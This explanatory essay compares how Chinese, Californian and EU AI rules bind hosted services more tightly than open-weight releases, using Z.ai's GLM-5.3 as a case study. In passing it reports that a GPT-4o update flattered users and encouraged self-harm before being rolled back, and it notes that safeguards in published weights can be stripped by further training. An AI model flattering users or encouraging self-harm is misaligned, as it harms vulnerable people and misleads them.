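# Why AI rules often bind hosted services more tightly than open-weight releases

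## Hosted services, open weights and the two principles in conflict

A company can release an AI model to the public in two main ways. It can offer the model as a hosted service, running it on servers the company controls and letting people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). Or it can publish the model's weights, the learned numbers that together with the architecture make up a working model, so that anyone can run a copy. Many AI rules place duties on whoever runs a service, because authorities can name that company, inspect it and order it to stop. They have no comparable power over thousands of people with their own copies. The rules may therefore put the greatest burden on the kind of release that is easiest to correct.

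Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers only hosted access. News reports often call open-weight models "open source", but most developers publish the weights without the training code or data, and some attach licences that restrict use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges these deployment modes on a seven-step scale. The scale runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat apps, APIs, APIs that let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and downloadable weights, to weights, data and code released without any restriction. The step from API to download matters most for control, because a person who has the weights no longer needs the developer's servers.

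### One model before and after publication

GLM-5.3, a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was released both as a hosted service and as open weights within a few weeks in 2026. Z.ai presented it on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become unexpectedly good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai at first gave access to selected security partners, who worked with the model in controlled environments. Z.ai then widened hosted access before it released the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month and an API that charged by the amount of text.

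During this hosted phase, Z.ai had the controls that any company has over its own service. Requests passed through its servers, so it could see what people did with the model. It could close the account of a customer who misused the model, or switch the model off entirely. It could also change a filter or the model itself, and every customer would get the new version with their next request. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) attributes the same powers to closed developers in general.

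*GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the weights were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, by 28 August. Z.ai had already conceded in its announcement that it would be unable to control how people modified or used them. A copy on somebody else's machine need not send anything back to Z.ai. The company can still close an account on its own service, but the account holder can download the same model. It can publish a repaired version, but this helps only those who install it. It can also delete the files from Hugging Face, but copies already made will keep working.

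Those copies multiplied quickly. noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review by an Italian IT firm, lists a count of 94,403 downloads on 2 September. A few days later, Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 for the past month. Downloads are a poor measure of users because one automated system can fetch the same files many times. The card also listed three fine-tuned versions and 37 quantized ones, which store the weights at lower precision to save memory. If Z.ai corrected its own files, none of these versions would change.

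### Why a developer cannot take weights back

OpenAI has released both hosted and open-weight models, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, use one of each to show the difference. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and OpenAI could not have undone that release in the same way. Casper and colleagues are comparing what OpenAI could do in each case, and they do not describe a failed attempt to recall gpt-oss.

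Withdrawing published weights still has some effect. Bengio and colleagues note that when a site such as Hugging Face removes a model, many casual users will not find it elsewhere, though a determined user will if someone has stored or reposted a copy. Licences offer little more control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese developers used Meta's open-weight models for military purposes although the licence forbade it.

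Reversibility, meaning how far a developer can withdraw or correct a release after someone finds a problem, is thus a matter of degree, and even hosted models are not fully reversible. A developer that shuts down a service cannot recall the attack code that a customer obtained the day before. Thieves may also copy closed weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Still, the developer of a hosted model can stop further misuse by everyone who depends on its servers, as the 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 showed. A developer can also start with hosted access and publish the weights later, as Z.ai did, but it cannot take back weights it has already published.

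Publishing a model's weights also makes its safeguards easier to remove. A host can place filters around a model, but a user who runs a private copy can leave them out. Safety training changes the weights themselves, so the copy includes it, but users can often remove it by further training.

### When an open model runs on someone else's servers

Open-weight models do not always run on private machines. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters, and its full files take up 1,508 gigabytes. Cornelißen lists quantized versions as small as 217 gigabytes, though the smallest has clearly lower quality. A desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, costing somewhat more than €10,000, could just about load a mid-sized version of 467 gigabytes. Cornelißen concludes that the model is practical mainly for hosting companies and for firms with their own clusters of graphics processors.

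An inference host is a company that runs someone else's open-weight model and sells access to it. To customers, the model looks like any other hosted service, and the host has much the same controls as the developer of a closed model. Control has moved from the model's developer to the host, and there may be dozens of hosts. Once the weights are public, the controls are distributed as follows.

| Control | On Z.ai's own service | On an inference host | On a private copy |
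|---|---|---|---|
| See how people use the model | Z.ai | The host | The person running it |
| Block a user | Z.ai | The host, among its own customers | Nobody outside |
| Patch the model | Z.ai, for all its customers | The host, if it chooses to update | The person running it, if they choose to |
| Withdraw the model | Z.ai | The host, from its own servers | Nobody outside |

Some open models may therefore be easier to govern in practice than one would expect from the word "open". If most people use a very large model through a few hosts, rules for hosts will reach most of its use. They will reach less of the use that worries security experts, since a well-funded attacker can rent or buy hardware and avoid the hosts. The rules are easier to avoid with smaller models. GLM-5.3-Flash, a related model with about 321 billion parameters, had 441,348 downloads on 2 September by noze's count, nearly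 five times as many as the large model.

Users also want open-weight models partly because no outside party controls them. Axios reported that after a breach of its systems, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the previous open-weight version, because safeguards on leading US models had blocked its requests for help with the investigation. Hospitals or law firms can keep sensitive records on their own premises, researchers can examine a model's internal workings, and speakers of small languages can adapt a model that its developer never meant for them.

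### Two principles

The first principle is that a less reversible release should face a higher evidence threshold, meaning that it should need stronger evidence of safety before it goes ahead. Several groups have stated versions of this principle. Özcan and colleagues, writing for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, say that open weights "come with no undo button" and want developers to open their models in proportion to demonstrated safety. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one.

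They argue that a developer partly controls the setting in which a hosted model runs, whereas published weights can end up anywhere. Publication also gives every kind of user access, from hobbyists to well-resourced teams, and a skilled team can remove the safeguards and pass the altered model to people who could not have done so themselves. They therefore conclude that evaluators should judge an open model by the most that a capable adversary could get out of its weights, but can judge a hosted model as the developer intends to run it. The same ability may therefore be tolerable behind an API but too dangerous to publish.

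Tse and colleagues come from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and from Z.ai, so the principle has support from a company whose business includes open releases. But Z.ai has an interest in how its conduct looks, and the framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as good practice. Cornelißen is more guarded, saying outsiders cannot judge what the two-week delay achieved.

The main objection is that reversibility is only one consideration. Another is marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Where a similar ability is already cheaply available, publication adds little danger, even though nobody can undo it. Cornelißen argues along these lines that anyone able to afford the hardware for GLM-5.3 could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. However, a commercial provider can refuse a request or close the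 account, which weakens the argument. Tse and colleagues accept the marginal-risk test and recommend only light measures for models well below the frontier. Bengio and colleagues caution against relying on the test alone, because a series of releases, each with a small marginal risk, can add up to a large increase in danger.

The second principle, "regulating the regulable", is that rules should fall on those whom authorities can find and compel. The phrase has no settled origin, but the reasoning is older than the present debate about AI. Bramble (2014), writing about online copyright infringement, explained why demands for action so often went to internet intermediaries, the companies that carry or store other people's material. Intermediaries could not hide behind anonymity as individual infringers could. They had more money, oversaw very large numbers of users, and could often prevent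 the harm at the lowest cost. Bramble wrote that such demands made "a certain amount of intuitive sense" and that people saw intermediaries as "more regulable".

Whether authorities can regulate someone can change. In *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the legal scholar Lessig argued against the belief that the internet was by nature beyond regulation. He said that how easily it could be regulated depended on its code, and that companies and governments could add layers that made behaviour easier to regulate. The same is true of open models to some extent. If their users gather at a few large hosts, authorities can compel those hosts to follow rules.

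Z.ai has applied a private version of the second principle in its licence for GLM-5.3. The licence lets almost anyone use, alter and sell the model, with one exception that noze sets out in detail. A company that sells access to models and has, with its affiliates, more than $10 billion in revenue over twelve months must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. This condition applies to the largest, well-known hosts but not to an anonymous user with a private copy.

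One principle concerns how much evidence a release needs, and the other concerns whom the law should bind. They conflict when lawmakers rely on duties that only the operator of a service can perform. Hosted models then face stricter rules than open-weight releases, even though a developer can still correct a hosted model but cannot recall published weights. Lawmakers can avoid the conflict by placing duties on developers before they publish the weights. Until then, the developer of an open-weight model is often as easy to find as any other company, and it alone decides whether to publish.

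### Three kinds of duty

How far a rule can reach an open model depends largely on when the duty falls due.

- **Duties before release** require a developer to test a model, assess its risks, document it or obtain permission. At this stage the developer still holds the only copy, whichever mode it intends to use.
- **Continuing duties** last after release. They include monitoring use, reporting incidents, correcting faults and withdrawing access.
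- **Duties after harm** require someone to pay compensation, accept a penalty or answer in court for damage that has occurred.

Continuing duties depend on someone controlling the running model. A company must learn of an incident to report it, and must be able to reach the machine running the model to stop the misuse. Tse and colleagues met this problem when they adapted an existing safety framework to open weights. For models of intermediate risk, the older framework relied on customer identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model was used. All three work only if the developer stands between the user and the model.

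The developer of an open model can instead study abuse of comparable hosted models, watch altered versions that people post publicly, and exchange warnings with other companies. Tse and colleagues recommend such methods but concede that these do not close the gap in visibility. An inference host could perform most continuing duties for its own customers, but only if the law applies to it as well as to the original developer.

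Duties that apply after harm can fall on someone who did not control the model when the harm occurred, but they still require someone to hold responsible, and open models make it harder to determine who that is. One company may train the model, a second may alter it, a third may host it, and an anonymous user may do the damage, perhaps in four different countries. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible when somebody modifies an open-weight model for a harmful purpose.

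None of this proves that existing law favours open releases, because only some rules have a service trigger, a legal condition that applies them only to someone who offers a service to the public. In a July 2025 survey, Özcan and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models advised developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release, and that China's 2023 measures on generative AI also covered both. They warned that Europe could still end up with two tiers, with close scrutiny for closed models and little oversight for open ones of similar ability. An imbalance can come from a law's wording or from a duty that applies to everyone but that only a host can carry out. A regulator could also create the opposite imbalance by requiring more tests before an open release than before a hosted one.

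## Legal texts that apply only to those who run a public service

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to those who run a service for the public. Özcan and colleagues counted them among the laws that cover both open and closed models. That is right for services, because a company that runs a chatbot for the Chinese public has the same duties whether it built the chatbot on published weights or on its own secret ones. But the rules place no duty on someone who only publishes weights. Two California laws also apply to those who run a service, though one of them, on marking AI-made images and sound, partly covers downloadable models.

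### Whom China's Interim Measures cover

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English text in AGORA, 2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies the Measures to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China. It excludes companies, universities and other bodies that research, develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, highlighted this exclusion when it compared the final text with the earlier draft.

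Article 22's definition of a provider includes anyone who offers generation through a programming interface, so an inference host that sells API access to the mainland public is a provider even if another company trained the model. The rules also cover foreign services that reach mainland users. Under Article 20, if such a service breaks the rules, the regulator calls on other agencies to take "technical measures", which presumably means blocking it.

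The Measures therefore do not exactly separate hosted models from open ones. They do not cover a Chinese company that sells API access only to customers abroad, or a bank that runs a model for its own staff. The wording makes it difficult to argue that a file of weights on a public website is itself a service to the public, since the service has to generate text, images or other content, and the weights generate nothing until somebody runs them. The Measures do not mention weights or open-source models.

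### From security assessment to illegal output

Under Article 17, providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms if their service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) write in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that every public-facing service must pass an assessment and file before launch, which is broader than what Article 17 requires. But Article 17 probably does cover a general chatbot that will discuss the news with anyone.

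A national standard in force since November 2025 details the assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), a translation from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, shows that it applies to "service providers", as the Measures do. A provider must sample the model's answers and find at least 90 percent of them free of 31 types of risk. The reference method for this test requires a bank of at least 2,000 questions, updated monthly. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including some on China's political system, beliefs and history. Before training, the provider must sample each data source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

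The 90 percent rule applies to the model's output before any filtering. If a laboratory trains its model to pass and then publishes the same weights, foreign users will get a model that passed the Chinese test. DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, was among the organisations that drafted the standard. But a pass is weak evidence about the dangers people fear most from irreversible releases. The 31 types range from subversion, separatism and obscenity to discrimination, copyright infringement and defamation. None is specifically about help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, although some such answers might come under "endangering national security".

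Services that complete the filing go on a public list. Graylin and Rosenwasser put the number at more than 700 by the end of 2025, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the exact figure as 748. The Cyberspace Administration's (国家网信办) notice of new filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), puts the total at 1,245 by 31 October 2026. Apps that call a model already on the list need only register with the regulator's local office, a lighter procedure that 955 had completed. These apps must display the name and number of the model they use. The totals do not show how many of the services run on open weights.

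Once a service is running, Article 9 makes the provider responsible for the content as its producer. Article 4 forbids material including incitement to subversion, promotion of terrorism or ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Article 7 covers work done long before launch, requiring lawful sources for training data and foundation models, and consent for the use of personal information. It also binds only providers, so a laboratory that never serves the mainland public has no duty under it, though China's general laws on copyright and personal information may still apply.

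Providers must also label generated images and video, and Graylin and Rosenwasser date mandatory labelling of AI content to September 2025. Here Chinese law reaches somewhat beyond the operator of a service. The labelling article refers to older rules on "deep synthesis", which cover AI-generated text, voices, images and virtual people. Xie, Ren and Zhou (解, 任 and 周, 2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from Han Kun, explain that these rules bind "technical supporters" as well as service providers, and that both must file their algorithms if the service can shape public opinion. A developer that helps another company run its service could well be a technical supporter, but it is less clear that a developer becomes one by posting weights publicly.

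Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report to the authorities. If a user is breaking the law through the service, the provider must warn them, limit the functions they can use or end their service, and must also keep the records and report the case. The standard adds automatic checks on what users type and suspension for people who repeatedly enter illegal material. Someone who has only published weights could retrain the model and post a new version, but could do almost nothing else on this list.

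A model that runs on the user's own device can still come under the standard. The regulator's list for September and October 2026 includes three services that run on phones. The provider of such a model must have users activate it through an official channel, keep a safety module with a keyword list and logs on the device, and send security patches whenever the device is online. A phone maker can meet these requirements because it controls the software around the model, but someone who downloads only the weights receives none of that software.

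### The same weights at home and abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Beijing trains a language model, uploads the weights to a foreign website and also runs a chatbot for users in mainland China. A company in Shanghai downloads the weights and uses them to build a public tutoring app. The Interim Measures assign duties as follows.

| Duty | Laboratory uploads the weights | Laboratory runs the chatbot | Company runs the tutoring app |
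|---|---|---|---|
| Security assessment and filing | None | Yes, if the service can shape public opinion or mobilise people | Yes, on the same condition, though registration may be enough |
| Lawful training data and models | None | Laboratory | Company, including for the model it downloaded |
| Responsibility for content | None | Laboratory | Company |
| Labelling | None | Laboratory | Company |
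| Stopping illegal output and reporting it | None | Laboratory | Company |

The registration procedure depends on how the Shanghai company uses the model. Under the regulator's notice, apps that call a filed model "through an API or other means" can use the lighter procedure. If the company buys access from the laboratory, it clearly qualifies. If it runs its own copy, "other means" might cover it. If it has also fine-tuned that copy, it is running a model that the laboratory never filed, so it seems safer to assume that a full filing is required.

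If the laboratory closed its chatbot but left the weights online, it would no longer have any of the duties in the table, even though people would still be using the model. A private user of the weights has none of these duties, and neither does a company that builds an app for customers in Brazil.

Some of the services that a law binds may not comply with it. The law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026), its monthly digest for July, that an official campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules. Three months later, the lists of filed and registered services held only about 2,200 entries. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a filed service can also break the rules, but they suggest that a great many products were not fully complying. CSET also questions how far the stricter parts of the standard can be enforced while Chinese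 companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

### Beijing's restraint towards open releases

China's government left published weights out of the Measures even though it had power over the developers. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that the government "certainly has the ability" to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, infers that officials did not see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk.

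Open releases have won China users and goodwill abroad and helped its start-ups attract investment and staff. Webster thinks the political risk at home is small. A dissident could in theory use an open model to get round censorship, but the most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. Anyone who wanted a large audience would still have to use platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. Webster adds that the leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones, so officials may expect serious dangers to appear first in the United States, giving them time to block a release.

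Webster thinks this could change if open models seriously increased the threat of cyberattacks on China, or if someone showed that a model could help create a new pathogen. Even then, the government might order developers to remove dangerous material from the training data, or to train the model to refuse, before resorting to a ban.

Webster's claim about officials' ability is better supported than the inference about what they thought. Officials can call companies in. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that they had discussed limits on overseas access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. But the lack of a ban does not prove that they examined each model and found it acceptable. They may have paid little attention to some releases, or disagreed among themselves. The next notable case fits Webster's view. Less than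 two weeks after the article appeared, the government let Z.ai publish the weights of GLM-5.3 despite the model's hacking ability.

### The export notice of October 2026

That autumn the government did introduce a rule that affects open releases, through export law. On 16 October China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The public had until 15 November to comment. Starting immediately, and until a revised catalogue takes effect, companies have to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for use there.

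In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Xie and Huang (谢 and 黄, 2026) explain how the commerce ministry would treat different ways of taking a restricted model abroad.

| Route to foreign users | Treatment under the proposal |
|---|---|
| API, app or online software | Outside the export controls |
| Light version on the user's own device | Outside the export controls |
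| Installation on servers abroad | Licence needed, with easier terms where the risk is lower, as on the company's own overseas cloud |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence, usually at once |
| Technology already public through open release or academic papers | Outside the export controls |

This trigger works in the opposite direction from the one in the Interim Measures. The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Publishing the weights, which is harder to reverse than hosting the model, is an export and carries a duty. A hosted service keeps the weights where they are, so the duty does not apply to it.

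This duty is light, though. The registration form covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. An open release has no single recipient or destination to enter, and the notice does not list test results among the main items. *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV's account Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and then released models openly. The commentary defends the policy, but it names the companies. It also gives examples of the draft's technical thresholds: more than 10^26 training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, or performance among the world's top ten.

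If the Beijing laboratory's model met the criteria, the laboratory would now have to register before uploading the weights. Its chatbot would still need the 90 percent pass rate and the banks of test questions. The laboratory would need less evidence of safety to release the weights, which it could never withdraw, than to run the chatbot, which it could shut down in an afternoon.

The draft's ban on exporting AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code would matter more. The draft would also restrict technology for finding software vulnerabilities. It is unclear how officials would apply these rules to a general model that can write malicious code among many other things. They probably wouldn't cover GLM-5.3 in any case, because its weights were already public. Some Chinese legal scholars want to go further and require security reviews before frontier weights are released, but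 none of these ideas had become law when *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) surveyed them in August.

### Two California laws

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to people in the state, with no minimum number of users. A companion chatbot is one that keeps up a human-like relationship with its users. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser's summary, the operator must disclose that the companion is an AI, have a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and remind minors to take breaks. Users can also sue.

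The duties in SB 243 apply only when someone operates the chatbot as a service. A start-up that offers a companion through an app has all of these duties, even if it downloaded the model from Hugging Face and had no part in training it. If a teenager's older brother downloads the same model and sets up a companion on the family computer, no company is operating the chatbot. The model's developer supplied only a component, and SB 243 does not require the developer to attach conditions to the weights.

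SB 942, California's AI provenance law, concerns images, video and audio, and has applied since August 2026. It covers anyone who creates a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. These developers must offer a free tool for checking whether their system made a given piece of content, and must embed hidden marks in what it generates.

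The definition refers to the creator of the system, so the developer of an open model could meet it. But monthly users are much easier to count for a website than for a downloadable file. A company with a popular image app will know when it passes a million users, whereas a laboratory that only publishes weights has just download figures to go by. It is also uncertain whether people with private copies count towards the million.

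SB 942 requires a covered developer that licenses its system to include a contract term obliging the licensee to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden marks. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, the developer must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This could work well with a business customer, because the developer knows who the customer is and can sue.

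A developer could put the same term into the public licence for an open-weight model. The MIT licence, which Z.ai used for GLM-5.2, has no such term, so a covered developer would apparently need a stricter licence for an image model. The term would be hard to enforce, because someone who strips the marking out of a private copy is unlikely to report it, and the files keep working after the developer revokes the licence. SB 942's rule therefore formally extends to downloadable models, but in practice it mostly binds licensees who are easy to find.

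California's AB 853, enacted in October 2025, moved the start of SB 942 to August 2026 and added a duty for websites that offer model weights or source code for download. From January 2027, these sites may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that fails to add the required marks. This duty applies more directly to open releases than the licence term does, because it takes effect when the files are distributed and falls on a company that California can identify. It also covers altered versions uploaded by other people, which the original developer cannot correct. If Hugging Face knew that someone had posted a version of an image model that did not add the marks, it would have to take that version down.

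The duty still falls on a service, but it covers distributing the model and applies even if nobody is running it. Because the duty covers only what a site does "knowingly", the site has little reason to test files that nobody has complained about, and people who already have a copy can pass it on by other routes. AB 853 also requires only that a model mark its output, so a site could lawfully offer a properly marked image model without any evidence that it was safe to publish. The law does not cover text models such as GLM-5.3. Any duty for their developers to assess catastrophic risk would come from SB 53, California's separate law on frontier AI.

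## Legal texts that cover both kinds of release on paper

Under the EU's AI Act, anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model and supplies it in the EU starts with the same duties, whether customers use an API or download the weights. China's service rules, by contrast, place no duty on someone who only publishes weights. The EU Act does exempt smaller open-weight models from some of the paperwork, and some duties on developers of the most capable models, such as protecting the weights from theft, serve no purpose once anyone can download them. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two laws on frontier models, follow a similar pattern.

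### When a model reaches the EU market

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets them. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines. Their examples of placing a model on the market include offering it through an API, a website chatbot or a phone app, and uploading it to a public repository. Supplying a model for free also counts. A developer that uploads a model to a site such as Hugging Face is the provider and has the provider's duties.

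As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is a systemic-risk model, with capabilities that match those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also classify a model below that threshold as a systemic-risk model.

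A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 threshold. Because developers plan their computing in advance, the notice can fall due before training starts. According to Recital 112 of the Act, early notice is especially valuable for models intended for open release, since the necessary measures may be harder to take after release. Early notice lets the Commission raise concerns while the developer still holds the only copy.

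A developer can avoid the duties by clearly excluding the EU from the model's distribution and use. The developer of a hosted model would normally enforce this by blocking European customers. The developer of an open-weight model could write the exclusion into the licence, though Europeans might still download the files. If another company builds an excluded model into a product for Europeans, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, even though it may know little about how the developer trained the model.

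### What an open licence exempts

Article 2(12) is the Act's broadest open-source exemption, but it covers AI systems, the finished products built around models. It exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned under Article 5 or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. A hobbyist's open-source tool for summarising notes is exempt, for example, but an open-source tool for screening job applicants will have to meet the high-risk rules when they start to apply in December 2027.

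The exemptions for models are in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). If a model qualifies, its provider does not have to:

- keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- supply documentation to companies that build products on the model;
- appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

The provider's two remaining duties are to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a summary of the content it used for training. The Commission reasons that a developer who publishes the weights, the architecture and instructions for use has already made the model fairly transparent. But people can learn little from the weights about the training data, or about whether the developer respected copyright.

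None of the exempt duties is a safety test, and these rules do not require dangerous-capability tests for hosted models below the systemic-risk line either. A small open model therefore does not get through on weaker evidence of safety than a hosted one. The waiver of the EU representative matters more for enforcement, because the representative gives European authorities someone to contact when the developer is in Beijing or San Francisco. The Act waives this requirement for developers of open models, who keep the least control over their models.

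Systemic-risk models get no exemption, no matter how open their licence is. Openness helps outsiders understand a model but does not make its dangerous abilities less dangerous. The Commission also does not accept added safeguards as grounds for removing a model from this class. A developer can, however, argue that its model is no longer among the most advanced. As leading models improve, this could help open-weight developers whose models exceed the 10^25-operation threshold but are far less capable than the leaders. The argument resembles a marginal-risk test, but it compares capabilities rather than the danger a release adds.

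### How a developer loses the exemption

To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that allows anyone to obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption by limiting use to research, forbidding redistribution, requiring a separate licence for some commercial uses or setting extra conditions for companies with many users. It may still ask for credit, verify who is downloading the model, and forbid uses that seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and objective.

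Z.ai's licence for GLM-5.3, which requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review, would probably fail this test. The condition depends on a company's revenue and not on what the company does with the model, although Z.ai could call the review a safety measure. The MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5.2 has no such condition. If either model counts as a systemic-risk model, its licence makes no difference.

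Many popular models have a licence that could qualify. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4 percent used permissive open-source licences, while 17.8 percent had custom licences with acceptable-use rules. Some of the 500 may be too small for the Act's general-purpose rules to cover them.

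A developer also loses the exemption if it charges for the model, licenses it free to academics but not to businesses, or makes users buy support before the model will work. The Commission treats requiring users' personal data as payment unless the developer needs the data only for security. But a developer may sell optional services alongside a free model, so one that publishes its weights and charges for its own API can apparently keep the exemption.

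### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies an open-weight model becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is that the modification uses a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 x 10^25 operations, that is about 6.7 x 10^24 operations, 67 times the amount at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the threshold.

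A company that crosses this line with a systemic-risk model has all the safety duties for the new version. Someone who removes a model's refusals with a little further training falls far below the line, and would also be hard to find. One could argue that removing the refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, which is the underlying test, but the threshold counts against that argument.

The guidelines say that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how a very large modification will change the risk. This implies that, before publishing the model, the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including the easy removal of safeguards.

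### What the Code of Practice asks before release

Article 55 of the European Union's *Artificial intelligence act* (2024) also requires providers of systemic-risk models to evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; track and report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Article does not distinguish between hosted and open-weight models.

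The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* spells out these duties, and its safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer can show that it complies. Meta, a leading publisher of open-weight models at the time, declined to sign (ALLAI, *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*, 2025). A company that does not sign still has these duties, but it must show the Commission by other means how it meets them, and it may receive more requests for information.

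In a statement published among artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the chapter's drafters wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. They also warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon be out of date.

The Code's pre-release rules are the same for open-weight and hosted models, but they make an open-weight model harder to approve than the same model behind an API. Signatories must treat their release strategy, and how easily an attacker could remove the guardrails, as possible sources of risk. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. If those people could get the weights, evaluators would have to fine-tune the model as an attacker would.

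Signatories must also choose safeguards that are robust enough for the way they distribute the model, and leave a safety margin in case someone disables them. Suppose a model can help with a serious cyberattack but refuses. The developer of a hosted version can point to the model's refusals, its own filters and its power to close accounts. To publish the weights, the developer would have to show that the refusals withstand further training, or that the risk is acceptable without them. Under the Code, a developer that can show neither should not proceed. The Code's suggested safeguards include holding back the weights at first, as Z.ai later did with GLM-5.3.

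This comes close to the principle that a less reversible release needs stronger evidence. But the Code sets no separate evidence threshold for open weights, and each developer defines the level of risk it considers acceptable. A developer could satisfy the Code's procedure by setting that level high, although the AI Office can challenge it.

### Two models, each released both ways

Suppose a company outside the EU trains a large model with 2 x 10^25 operations and a small one with 5 x 10^24, and the Commission has not classed the small one as a systemic risk. The company could offer each model as a hosted service or publish its weights for free under a fully open licence. The company's duties would be as follows.

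| Duty | Large, hosted | Large, open | Small, hosted | Small, open | Can the developer still perform it once the weights are public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Documentation for companies building on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| EU representative | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exempt | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for further training |
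| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the Commission | Yes | Yes | No | No | Already due before release |
| Evaluation | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes, but the results cannot change existing copies |
| Reducing systemic risk | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only in new versions and on its own service |
| Protection of weights | Yes | Until publication | No | No | No |
| Monitoring | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only from public signs and voluntary reports |
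| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only for incidents it learns about |
| Withdrawal or recall | If ordered | If ordered | If ordered | If ordered | It can remove its own files but not other people's copies |

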